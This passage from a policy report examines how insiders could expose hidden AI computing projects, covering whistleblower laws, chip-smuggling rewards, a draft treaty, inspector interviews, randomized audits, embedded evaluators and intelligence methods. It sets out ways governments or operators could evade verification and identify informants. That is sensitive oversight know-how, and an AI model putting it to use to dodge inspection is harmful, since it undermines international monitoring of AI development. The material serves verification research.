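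In July the same two representatives introduced part of their plan as the FRONTIER Act. The announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements but does not mention whistleblowers. The original bill would have blocked new state rules on these subjects. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full text was not yet public ten days later.

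### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

None of these AI laws or proposals offers a reward. The closest is a bill on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Smuggled chips are the nearest present equivalent to a hidden computing project, because the people running them have good reason to hide where the chips are. If the technician's warehouse were in Malaysia and held American chips diverted there illegally, the technician might receive a reward under the bill for reporting it.

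The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, accepts tips but has no reward programme. The Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, pays for information about money laundering and breaches of sanctions. However, most export cases now fall under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which FinCEN's rewards do not clearly cover, according to the law firm site whistleblower.law. Prosecutors used to bring some export cases under a sanctions law that the rewards do cover.

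The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would close this gap. According to the Office of Representative Kean, a sponsor of the House version, people whose original and credible information led to an investigation and a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of that fine. Foreign citizens could qualify. The bureau would have to set up a secure online portal, keep reporters' identities confidential and protect them from retaliation. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from an AI policy institute, says the fines would fund the programme.

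The sums could be large because the bureau can fine a violator up to twice the value of an illegal shipment. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 5,000 chips would be worth $150 million, and the maximum fine would be $300 million. The technician could receive between $30 million and $90 million. In practice, the bureau might impose a much smaller fine or find that the smuggler was a shell company with no money.

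The bureau might also impose no fine. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that the bureau is reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew it was breaking the rules. Insiders may be able to supply that evidence, such as emails in which managers discuss a false customer, but outsiders usually cannot. Lawfare describes how the research firm TechInsights examined an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei and found signs that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made it. TSMC then told the American authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China.

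The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) dates the last action on the Senate bill to 21 May. The House must approve the Senate bill before the president can sign it.

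Even if the programme became law, it would help expose only some hidden computing projects. A company that bought its chips legally and concealed them in its own country would not have broken export rules, and neither would a state that made its own chips. The programme could still help expose a state project that relied on smuggled hardware, since drivers, brokers and warehouse workers abroad might report the smuggling to claim a reward.

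### Classified projects

Protection is weakest when a government is hiding the project. Suppose the warehouse belonged to an American intelligence agency and its contents were classified. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU directive does not override member states' rules on classified information.

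Employees of American intelligence agencies and of their contractors have some protection. They can report to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside an agency, or to the intelligence committees of Congress. The law forbids their employers to punish them for this, but it relies mainly on the executive branch to enforce the ban. If the president had approved the project, the people protecting the technician would work for the president. Congress might be more independent, although some of its members might already know about the project and support it.

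Defence contractors' employees have separate protections, which Congress is considering strengthening. The Senate has passed a bill to protect them when a federal official orders the retaliation, and the House considered its own version in July 2026, according to Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*. This would help protect the technician if an official told the maintenance firm to dismiss them. Another proposal would create a system for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department. The proposal includes protected disclosures but leaves other details vague, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

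A legal channel is also of little use if nobody acts on the reports. The Office of Special Counsel receives disclosures from most federal employees outside the intelligence agencies. In fiscal 2025 it referred only 27 of 2,535 disclosures for investigation. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* gives this figure, which comes from a law firm's analysis of the office's data. Many of the other disclosures may have been weak or outside the office's authority, but a potential whistleblower could reasonably doubt that reporting would achieve anything.

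These protections would not apply if the technician went to a newspaper or a foreign verifier instead. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for each count of disclosing national defence information without authorisation, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. An international agreement could require its members to change such laws, but none of the statutes and bills described here lets anyone lawfully give classified information to a foreign inspector.

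### China and other countries without such protection

An employee in China would face greater risks. Under Chinese criminal law, illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations ordinarily carries five to ten years in prison, and the most serious cases can bring a life sentence or the death penalty. The authorities have wide discretion over what counts as a state secret, so a technician could not safely assume that the location of a private company's data centre was public.

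Under rules from 2021, China's market regulators can pay up to one million yuan (about $140,000) to people who report serious violations such as unsafe food or medicines, and they can pay insiders more than other reporters. If China made it illegal for companies to hide computing projects, it could offer similar rewards to people who report hidden projects. These rewards would help the Chinese government find companies that disobeyed it, but would not help another country find a project that the Chinese government had ordered.

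In that case, a colleague could be paid for reporting a technician who contacted a foreign verifier. Since 2022 China's Ministry of State Security has paid citizens who report threats to national security, with more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable information. The proposed American reward for exposing chip smuggling would be open to Chinese citizens and could be worth far more than that, but American law could not protect them from arrest in China.

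Many other countries have no general whistleblower law, or have one that covers only corruption or public employees. The technician's legal position would therefore depend heavily on where the warehouse was, and an operator free to choose the location could pick a country where workers had the least protection.

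## How could staff of a secret government project speak to a foreign inspector?

A government hiding a classified computing project would control the police, the phone network and the border. It could therefore stop its staff from telling a foreign inspector about the project, even if it had signed an international agreement that made doing so legal.

Researchers have designed several ways for staff to speak to foreign inspectors, all of which need some cooperation from the government. A government that planned to cheat might still cooperate, because refusing would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could also treat refusal itself as a violation.

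### Scheduled visits to a secure building

Baker and colleagues propose that employees report in person, inside a building that the verifier secures. They propose this because encryption and anonymity tools such as Tor protect a message as it crosses the internet, but do not help someone who works in front of a camera or whose employer has tampered with their laptop.

Anyone who went alone to speak to an inspector would attract attention, so the agreement would require the inspected party to send relevant employees on regular short visits. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, whether or not they had something to report, so the employer would not know who had talked.

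The verifier could ask only questions that both sides had agreed in advance, such as whether the employee had worked at a site missing from the official list. Employees could describe a suspected violation in enough detail for an investigation, but they could not hand over models, data or code. These limits protect the inspected party's secrets. The employer could check that the verifier kept to them by asking staff afterwards whether anyone had pressed them for more. But a manager who asks what the inspectors wanted to know can easily go on to ask what the employee told them.

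Some employees will have seen a violation without realising it. An electrician might have wired 40 racks of AI chips in a building the government had declared as ordinary storage. Baker and colleagues would therefore let staff check the official claims about their own work. In the simplest version, the inspected party loads its claims, including its training code and how it divides computing between projects, onto one computer. The employee reads the relevant parts while a representative of each side watches from where neither can see the screen or keyboard.

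The verifier takes away only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the files and would change if anyone altered them. It uses the hash to confirm that the employee saw the same claims the inspected party had made elsewhere. The inspected party keeps the contents secret from the verifier, and its representative cannot see what the employee is reading, which makes it harder to intimidate the employee.

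### Who would receive an invitation?

A cheating government could leave its accomplices off the staff list or send impostors in their place. The verifier could search scientific publications and social media for people missing from the list, and test whether those who came had the knowledge their jobs required. It could also compare the number of staff with what is normal for such work. Employees who attended could also reveal that a colleague was missing.

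These checks suit a known AI laboratory, because an outsider can tell roughly how many people to expect. For example, the developers of three prominent models from 2023 and 2024 each publicly listed between 287 and 1,254 contributors. The checks are harder to apply to a hidden site, where staff such as the maintenance crew are not publicly named.

On the other hand, more kinds of worker would know about a hidden site than about a false claim at a declared one. Baker and colleagues list construction, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people who handle finance, purchasing and contracts. Many of them work for companies too large for the verifier to meet everyone. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Suppose 20 people at a company of this size knew about a hidden site and the verifier invited 1,000 employees at random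 each year. The chance of inviting at least one of the 20 would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent a year, and that person might still say nothing.

Inviting everyone to talk is more practical in small professions. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices built into chips would probably need specialists in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in this field, including graduate students, and another estimated at least 200 in Europe. A verifier could give most of these researchers a chance to talk.

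Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the design could fail if a government divided up the work so carefully, and chose such loyal people, that every accomplice would lie. They would add financial rewards, asylum and training that encouraged reporting, but they are unsure whether these would be enough against a determined effort. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept tens of thousands of people quiet for years, which suggests that their doubt is reasonable, although those workers never had a private meeting with a foreign inspector.

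### A draft treaty with a right to report

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a model treaty with provisions for reporting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would have to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring under an Executive Council, which would at first include only those two countries.

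Article X protects anyone who gives credible information in good faith about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including concealed chips and undeclared data centres. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, and also relatives and close associates put at risk by the report. Governments could not prosecute or imprison these people, cancel their visas or restrict their movement, and secrecy agreements that limited their reports would be void. Members would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty.

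These protections go much further than any national law now in force. Like the earlier nuclear proposals, though, they rely on the accused government to keep its word. The Council could respond to mistreatment by calling for sanctions or requiring the government to give up AI hardware. But it can act only by consensus, so either of its two founding members could veto a penalty against itself.

The same rule applies to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Once the Council approved one, the host government would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials from another member could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors would need approval from both the host and the country that asked for the visit, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But China and the United States could each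 veto an inspection in their own country.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft partly relies, instead lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. But Scher points out that no country has ever requested one. Governments may be reluctant to make an accusation that could prove wrong or invite a similar demand in return.

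Article X also puts the people it protects at risk. The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden site in China, the Chinese government would apparently receive the report. Another clause requires the technical body to protect the engineer's identity, but the report's details might still identify the engineer if only a few people knew about the site. Insiders would be safer if the treaty required the technical body to withhold reports about a country from that country's government until inspectors were ready to act.

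Scher and colleagues do not specify a payment. They note that rewards could encourage reports but might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. In his later paper, Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI development a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. A leader could make such a declaration and break it in private, but staff who received the secret order could then cite the public statement.

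### Hiding what prompted an inspection

Scheduled visits to the verifier's office conceal who talked, but what the verifier does afterward may reveal it. If inspectors arrive at a warehouse a week after five of its technicians visited the office, the operator will suspect those five.

Baker and colleagues recommend that a verifier with inconclusive evidence first ask the inspected party for clarification. The verifier could then interview more people, inspect a suspicious site more closely and, in an extreme case, demand that some data centres switch off while it investigated. This approach avoids serious accusations based on weak evidence, but the inspected party learns something from every step about what the verifier has heard.

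An auditor can weaken the connection between reports and inspections by choosing some inspections at random. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, work out how much protection this gives. In their model, an auditor oversees C organisations, receives confidential reports about them, and picks one organisation to audit on each of T occasions. An organisation wants to find out whether a particular report exists. Richter and Kusner assume that it knows how the auditor chooses, sees every audit and knows about all the other reports.

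The organisation can use any rule it likes to decide. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the chance that it concludes "someone reported" when someone did. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the chance that it reaches the same conclusion when nobody did. The guarantee is that, for every possible rule,

TPR ≤ FPR + δ

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the auditor sets. Suppose δ is 0.1. An employer whose rule produced a false alarm 5 percent of the time could detect a real report at most 15 percent of the time. If it began with even odds, watching the audits could raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50 to at most 55 percent, a gain of δ/2.

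In return, the auditor must often audit the wrong organisation. In the simplest method, the auditor ignores the reports with a fixed probability and chooses at random, and otherwise audits the organisation with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that, with C organisations, this method misses the most-reported one at least (C − 1)/C − δ of the time. With ten organisations and δ at 0.1, that is 80 percent. An auditor who ignored every report would miss it 90 percent of the time, so the reports would help very little.

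Their own method adds random noise to each organisation's number of reports, then audits the organisation with the highest total. A big enough lead outweighs the noise. The table applies their formulas to the first of 12 audits, with δ at 0.1 and ten organisations, nine of them tied behind the leader. In this case, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.4 reports.

| Lead of the most-reported organisation | Chance of auditing it by simple randomising | Chance of auditing it with noisy totals |
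|---|---|---|
| 1 report | At most 20% | 13% |
| 5 reports | At most 20% | 32% |
| 10 reports | At most 20% | 63% |
| 20 reports | At most 20% | 97% |

The method works well when many people report the same organisation, as they might at a large company with a poor safety record, but a hidden project may produce only one report. If a site had a 10 percent chance of an audit without that report, the auditor could not raise the chance above 20 percent under the guarantee, whatever method it used. A verifier that wanted to act on a single credible source would have to accept a larger δ, which would put the source at greater risk.

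A hidden site would also be one of many possible buildings, not one of ten known organisations. Suppose a report raised the chance of a visit to a particular warehouse from 0.1 to 10 percent. This would satisfy the guarantee with δ at 0.1, but a visit would be 100 times as likely after a report as without one, so an operator who saw inspectors arrive could be fairly sure that someone had talked. The guarantee limits how often this happens, but it does not ensure that every inspection leaves the operator in doubt.

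A verifier would need to visit many ordinary buildings at random to give a source real cover. MIRI's draft treaty leaves little room for this, because it allows challenge inspections only on credible information and caps them at 20 a year in each country. A separate quota of random inspections would work better, but governments would probably resist opening military or commercial sites that nobody suspected.

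Richter and Kusner tested their method only in simulations, and they assume that the auditor keeps the reports secret. Their guarantee weakens with each report a person files, and three reports triple that person's δ. It offers no protection if the auditor leaks its visitor records, or if inspectors go straight to a room that only two people could have told them about.

### Interviews with an official in the room

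Inspectors can also question staff who have not volunteered information, and look for contradictions. For example, they could ask several technicians separately how many racks they serviced last month and check the answers against the official declaration. Honest but poorly informed employees are useful because they do not know which answer they are supposed to give.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors may already interview any member of a facility's staff to establish relevant facts, but representatives of the inspected state must be present. The state can object to questions that it considers irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the state receives the question in writing and replies itself. The inspectors cannot make anyone answer, but they can record a refusal in their report, where it may count against the state.

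Interviewing employees while a government official listens helps inspectors clear up technical questions, such as why a tank is larger than the declared production requires. But the official's presence gives employees no safe way to contradict the government.

The United Nations tried to arrange interviews in Iraq without a government official present. In November 2002 Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to private interviews at a place of their choosing, and allowed them to take scientists and their families abroad. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and that all of them had insisted on having an Iraqi official present. Blix thought they might want evidence that they had not said anything the authorities would dislike. By 7 March, after heavy international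 pressure, 10 of the 38 people asked had agreed to speak privately, seven of them in the previous week. The war began less than two weeks later, before the inspectors had interviewed anyone abroad.

A right to a private interview does not help much if employees can decline it. The official in the room was a threat to the scientists, but could also vouch for their loyalty. Compulsory visits for everyone, as Baker and colleagues propose, would work better than individual requests because nobody would have to explain why they had agreed to talk.

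The escorts also harmed Iraq. Scientists who denied that it still had banned weapons were right, but foreign governments had good reason to discount what they said in front of an official. A government that is keeping an agreement therefore makes its staff's denials more believable by letting them speak without an official present.

MIRI's draft treaty partly repeats the old arrangement. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do AI research that the treaty bans, or who now work in related fields, but the researcher's home state could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The concern is legitimate because a rival's interviewer might try to recruit the researcher as a spy or obtain trade secrets. As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office employ citizens of third countries as interviewers. A Chinese engineer might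 find it easier to justify talking to a Brazilian than to an American, and the Chinese government might worry less about what the Brazilian would learn.

Regular interviews with AI researchers would not need a large organisation. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing each of them for an hour four times a year would take 20,000 hours, which 20 interviewers could manage if each spent 1,000 hours a year in interviews. Covering chip companies in the same way would need a much larger organisation, since Scher and colleagues put their combined workforce at around a million.

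### Could a machine detect the lies?

Better lie detection would make interviews much more useful. The best-known attempt, the polygraph, records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while a person answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

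The US National Research Council published the main review of the evidence on polygraph tests in 2003. It found that tests about a specific incident performed well above chance but well below perfection. It expected screening tests, which ask general questions about possible wrongdoing, to be less accurate. The council gave the example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who take a test more accurate than it thought screening was likely to be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Reducing that number to about 40 would mean catching only two spies. Guilty people can also learn to pass, and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

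An inspector looking for a hidden computing project has a slightly easier task, because the question is whether a group is lying. At its more sensitive setting, the test flags 80 percent of liars and 16 percent of honest people. It would therefore flag about 16 of a site's 20 employees if all were lying, and about three if all were honest. But if only two of the 20 knew the secret and lied, it would flag four or five, too close to three to reliably distinguish the group from an honest one. The comparison also assumes that the test's mistakes are independent and that nobody has trained the staff to beat it.

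Scher lists research into lie detection among the options for enforcing a halt to AI development. He would use lie detection on researchers and on public officials who were likely to know about secret projects, and argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues agree that a more reliable test would strengthen interviews, but they decline to recommend building one and leave it off their list of research priorities because it could be abused.

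The objection is especially strong for a system that depends on secret reporting. An employer with an accurate lie detector could ask every technician who had visited the verifier's office whether they had reported anything. Equal-length visits and random inspections would then not protect them. A government could also use the device to find dissidents or choose loyal staff for a hidden project. Agreements could restrict who used it, but the governments most likely to hide a project would have the least reason to obey them.

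### Evaluators who already work inside AI companies

Some AI companies have recently let outsiders work alongside their staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, was receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but the evaluators could examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

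Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require them to remove some sensitive details. Embedded evaluators can also speak directly to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An employee worried about a project can therefore talk to an outsider during an ordinary working day.

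Developers' power to remove details has already limited what an outside reviewer could publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Redactions were much less of an obstacle in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published earlier that year, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in that report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

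A foreign inspector would probably face more redactions than METR did, because a rival government would be reading the material. METR's right to disclose that material had been redacted would be worth copying. If inspectors could announce that a government had withheld most of the relevant evidence, other countries would know how much weight to give a favourable report.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo planned to have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own safety tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give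 evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

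Companies invited all these evaluators, who mainly study how AI models behave. Inspectors looking for hidden computing would need access that the host could not reduce during an inspection. One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly allow American and Chinese auditors to work inside organisations that posed a high risk of doing banned research.

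Resident auditors can enter only the buildings a government has declared, so they would not meet a hidden site's staff at work. They might still notice people leaving to work at a hidden site. The draft treaty would let the verifier track where former AI researchers work. If several engineers left a declared laboratory for jobs that nobody could confirm, the verifier would know whom to ask for in the next round of interviews.

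## What can be learned without the suspect's cooperation?

An inspected party can restrict an evaluator's visit, have an official sit in on interviews or leave a site off its list. It has less control over what foreign intelligence services, reporters and neighbours find out. They rely on signs visible from outside the project, such as a scientist who stops publishing or a large order for generators.

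### A gap in the physics journals

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. American physicists did not respond in print to this important discovery. By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he looked through some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its own research.

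Flerov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, largely at Leo Szilard's urging. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so a sudden gap stood out, and Flerov knew which papers to expect, including replies to his own. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Igor Golovin, a Soviet bomb scientist, as saying that "the complete lack of any American response" to the discovery helped convince the Soviets that America was developing the bomb.

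Flerov could not tell from the gap where the work was going on or how far it had got. In *David Holloway’s Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian explains that Soviet intelligence already had a much better source. In October 1941 a spy in London had passed on a secret British report, which concluded that a bomb was possible within a few years and would take about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Moscow did nothing with it. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

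Flerov's letter may have had little direct effect, because Stalin ordered a small project only in September 1942, after separate information arrived about German work on a bomb. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, saw the British report that autumn and judged that very good physicists had written it. The spies had obtained the report a year earlier, but recognising that it was genuine required an expert.

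A verifier looking for secret AI work would learn less from missing papers than from finding out where researchers had gone. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so outsiders do not expect to see it. If an agreement banned some kinds of research, everyone who obeyed would also stop publishing on those subjects.

### Watching the people who could do the work

Rotblat wanted scientific organisations to keep a register of experts and look for people who changed jobs or fell silent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes much the same proposal for AI. It estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, and suggests confirming that they are not working on secret national projects.

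Other sources count the relevant people differently. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI, while about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. In his later paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter. Including every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company would raise the total to tens of millions.

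The length of the list matters because people also change jobs or stop publishing for ordinary reasons. Suppose an agency watches 10,000 researchers, a tenth of whom do so each year, and a hidden project recruits 50 of them. The agency would have about 1,045 people to investigate, and only one in 21 would be working on the project. If it watched 500 leading researchers and the project recruited ten, it would have about 59 people to investigate, and one in six would be working on the project. But a government could avoid the shorter list by recruiting able students or engineers from related fields.

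A group of departures is more revealing than a single one. Many researchers leave their companies each year, but it would be odd if eight specialists in the same kind of training software left within a few months and nobody could confirm where any of them now worked. A careful government could avoid even this sign by leaving the specialists in their public posts and having them do the secret work part-time.

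Monitoring would be hardest just after an agreement took effect. Scher speculates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level if the research became illegal. Thousands of people would then be changing jobs at about the same time, which would make it easier for a government to recruit some of them secretly. To follow these moves, an agency would need to record where people worked before the agreement began.

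### Money, hiring and traps

Scher distinguishes between monitoring known high-risk organisations and searching for unknown ones. For a known organisation, an agency could intercept communications, look for payments for chip rentals or new staff, and talk to researchers and people close to them. To find an unknown project, it would first have to work out who had the motive and the means to start one.

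Computing projects cost enough to leave a financial trail. Epoch AI's cost model for large data centres assumes about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million and a 1-megawatt site about $38 million, though small sites may cost more per megawatt. A company would find it hard to hide $380 million from its auditors and banks, but a major military power could include it as a minor item in a classified budget. Other countries' agencies might then have to look for payments made abroad to suppliers of chips or cooling equipment.

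Scher expects that people who oppose the rules on principle might reveal themselves by publishing their results or organising events. He notes that the IAEA already collects scientific literature to look for undeclared nuclear work. Similar monitoring would help find defiant academics and amateurs, but a government with a secret project would forbid its staff to publish.

Scher also suggests sting operations. An officer could pose as a recruiter for an illegal project, or as a customer who wanted to rent chips without records, and see who agreed. Even a few publicised stings might make real recruitment harder, because every researcher who received an offer would wonder whether it was a trap. But stings would do little against a government that hired openly for a classified programme. Its recruits would believe, perhaps correctly, that their country's law allowed the work.

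Arms control agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to check on each other with satellites and other remote sensors, known as "national technical means", and forbade interference with them. The agreements did not protect spies, so an employee who secretly informed a foreign government would still be committing a crime at home.

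### Recruiting a source and checking what they say

Case officers recruit and run secret sources. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, wrote *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, about how this work is changing. In the stages he describes, the officer spots someone with access to secrets, assesses them, develops a relationship, recruits them and then handles them, which means meeting or exchanging messages without anyone noticing.

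Case officers traditionally look for four motives: money, ideology, compromise (something the person wants to keep hidden) and ego. Mulligan thinks AI researchers are unusual because many are troubled by their own work. Some might respond to the argument that the West must stay ahead of China. Others care much more about the danger from AI, and he would tell them that only the United States can ensure people develop it carefully. That pitch would suit a national agency better than an international verifier, which could make the simpler argument that the project breaks a promise meant to protect everyone.

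An officer also has to recognise useful information. Mulligan warns that officers mostly look for what headquarters has asked for, and might not report a remark about chipmaking equipment because they don't know it matters. He recommends basic AI training for all officers. With a hidden computing project, the remark might come from someone with no connection to AI, such as a plumber who wondered why a grain store needed so much chilled water.

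Many of the best sources were volunteers who walked into an embassy and offered to help. Mulligan says that most such volunteers are fabricators, deranged people, or "dangles" sent by a hostile service to deceive. An agency that turned them all away would lose the good sources too, so it has to check them.

Small drones could cheaply check whether a source works where they claim to and meets the people they describe. Mulligan also cites an AI system that used facial movements and gaze to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy, though he expects it to do worse outside the laboratory.

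Fabricators can use AI as well. A dishonest official could give a language model their own past reports, an organisation chart and some colleagues' names, and ask it to invent plausible new secrets. If they ran the model on their own computer, no outside company would see the request. Mulligan notes that forging convincing photographs or documents used to require an intelligence agency's help, but anyone with a generative AI model can now try.

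Photographs made Mordechai Vanunu credible in 1986, but a photograph of AI racks in a basement would now prove little by itself. Serial numbers copied from the chips would be more useful, because a verifier could compare them with the manufacturer's sales records and check whether those chips were missing from their declared location. A street address would be even better if the verifier had a way to inspect the site.

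### Does AI make spies more useful or less?

AI makes it riskier to meet a source. Following a trained officer used to take several teams with vehicles, which only the strongest security services could manage regularly. Security services can now do much of this with cameras and facial recognition, and can use software to search months of old footage for patterns, such as two people visiting the same park bench a week apart. A technician at a hidden site would probably be watched more closely than most citizens, so even brief contact with a foreigner could expose them.

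Surveillance still has limits. Mulligan imagines an intelligence officer who glues a memory card inside a paper cup and drops it in the street. Thousands of people drop litter every day, so a security service cannot examine every cup, but it can examine all those dropped by a suspected intelligence officer. Mulligan therefore expects intelligence agencies to rely more on officers who have no visible connection to their government.

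Mulligan nevertheless believes that human sources will become more valuable. As satellite images and other technical intelligence become cheap, every country will have them, so they will give no country much of an advantage. AI can also flood electronic channels with false material. If a government generated ten fake telephone calls for every real one, interception alone would be useless, but a person inside the organisation might know which calls were real. Human sources can also reveal what leaders intend, or what is on computers with no outside connection.

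Mulligan's argument concerns the value of one more source to an agency competing with its rivals, but a verifier cares about its chance of finding a hidden site at all. If better surveillance prevented nine out of ten recruitments, the remaining source would be extremely valuable, but most sites that could only be found through a human source would stay hidden. Mulligan accepts that human intelligence as a whole loses value as fewer people have access to the secrets. He offers reasoned predictions rather than data on recent operations, so we can't tell from his article whether agencies will recruit more sources or fewer.

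### What people outside the fence notice

Many people who owe the operator no loyalty know about a large data centre. Residents hear the generators, builders pour the foundations, local officials issue permits, and the electricity company has to plan the connection. Epoch AI's search for data centres gives a good idea of which of these people leave usable evidence.

Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park.

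Local paperwork supplies much of the detail. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. Applications may include building plans and the owner's name. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements have also helped. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the public utility in Memphis published a satellite picture with the substations for xAI's first Colossus data centre marked on it.

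Outsiders can also catch an operator in a false statement. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Analysts also knew which building to watch from Khazna's announcement, and the operator of a hidden project would not give them that information.

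Electricity companies' records contain many false leads. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", for which developers request power without firm plans to build. An operator could also convert a site that neighbours already know. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio began as a conventional one in 2017 and changed to advanced AI work in early 2025. Epoch AI expected its power demand to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Growth that large is obvious, but a few megawatts of AI chips in an existing hall might go unnoticed.

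### Secrets kept by local governments

Local officials sometimes know about a project but have promised not to discuss it. American developers often ask them to sign confidentiality agreements before disclosing who will use a site. These developers also often apply for permits under a code name or through a little-known subsidiary.

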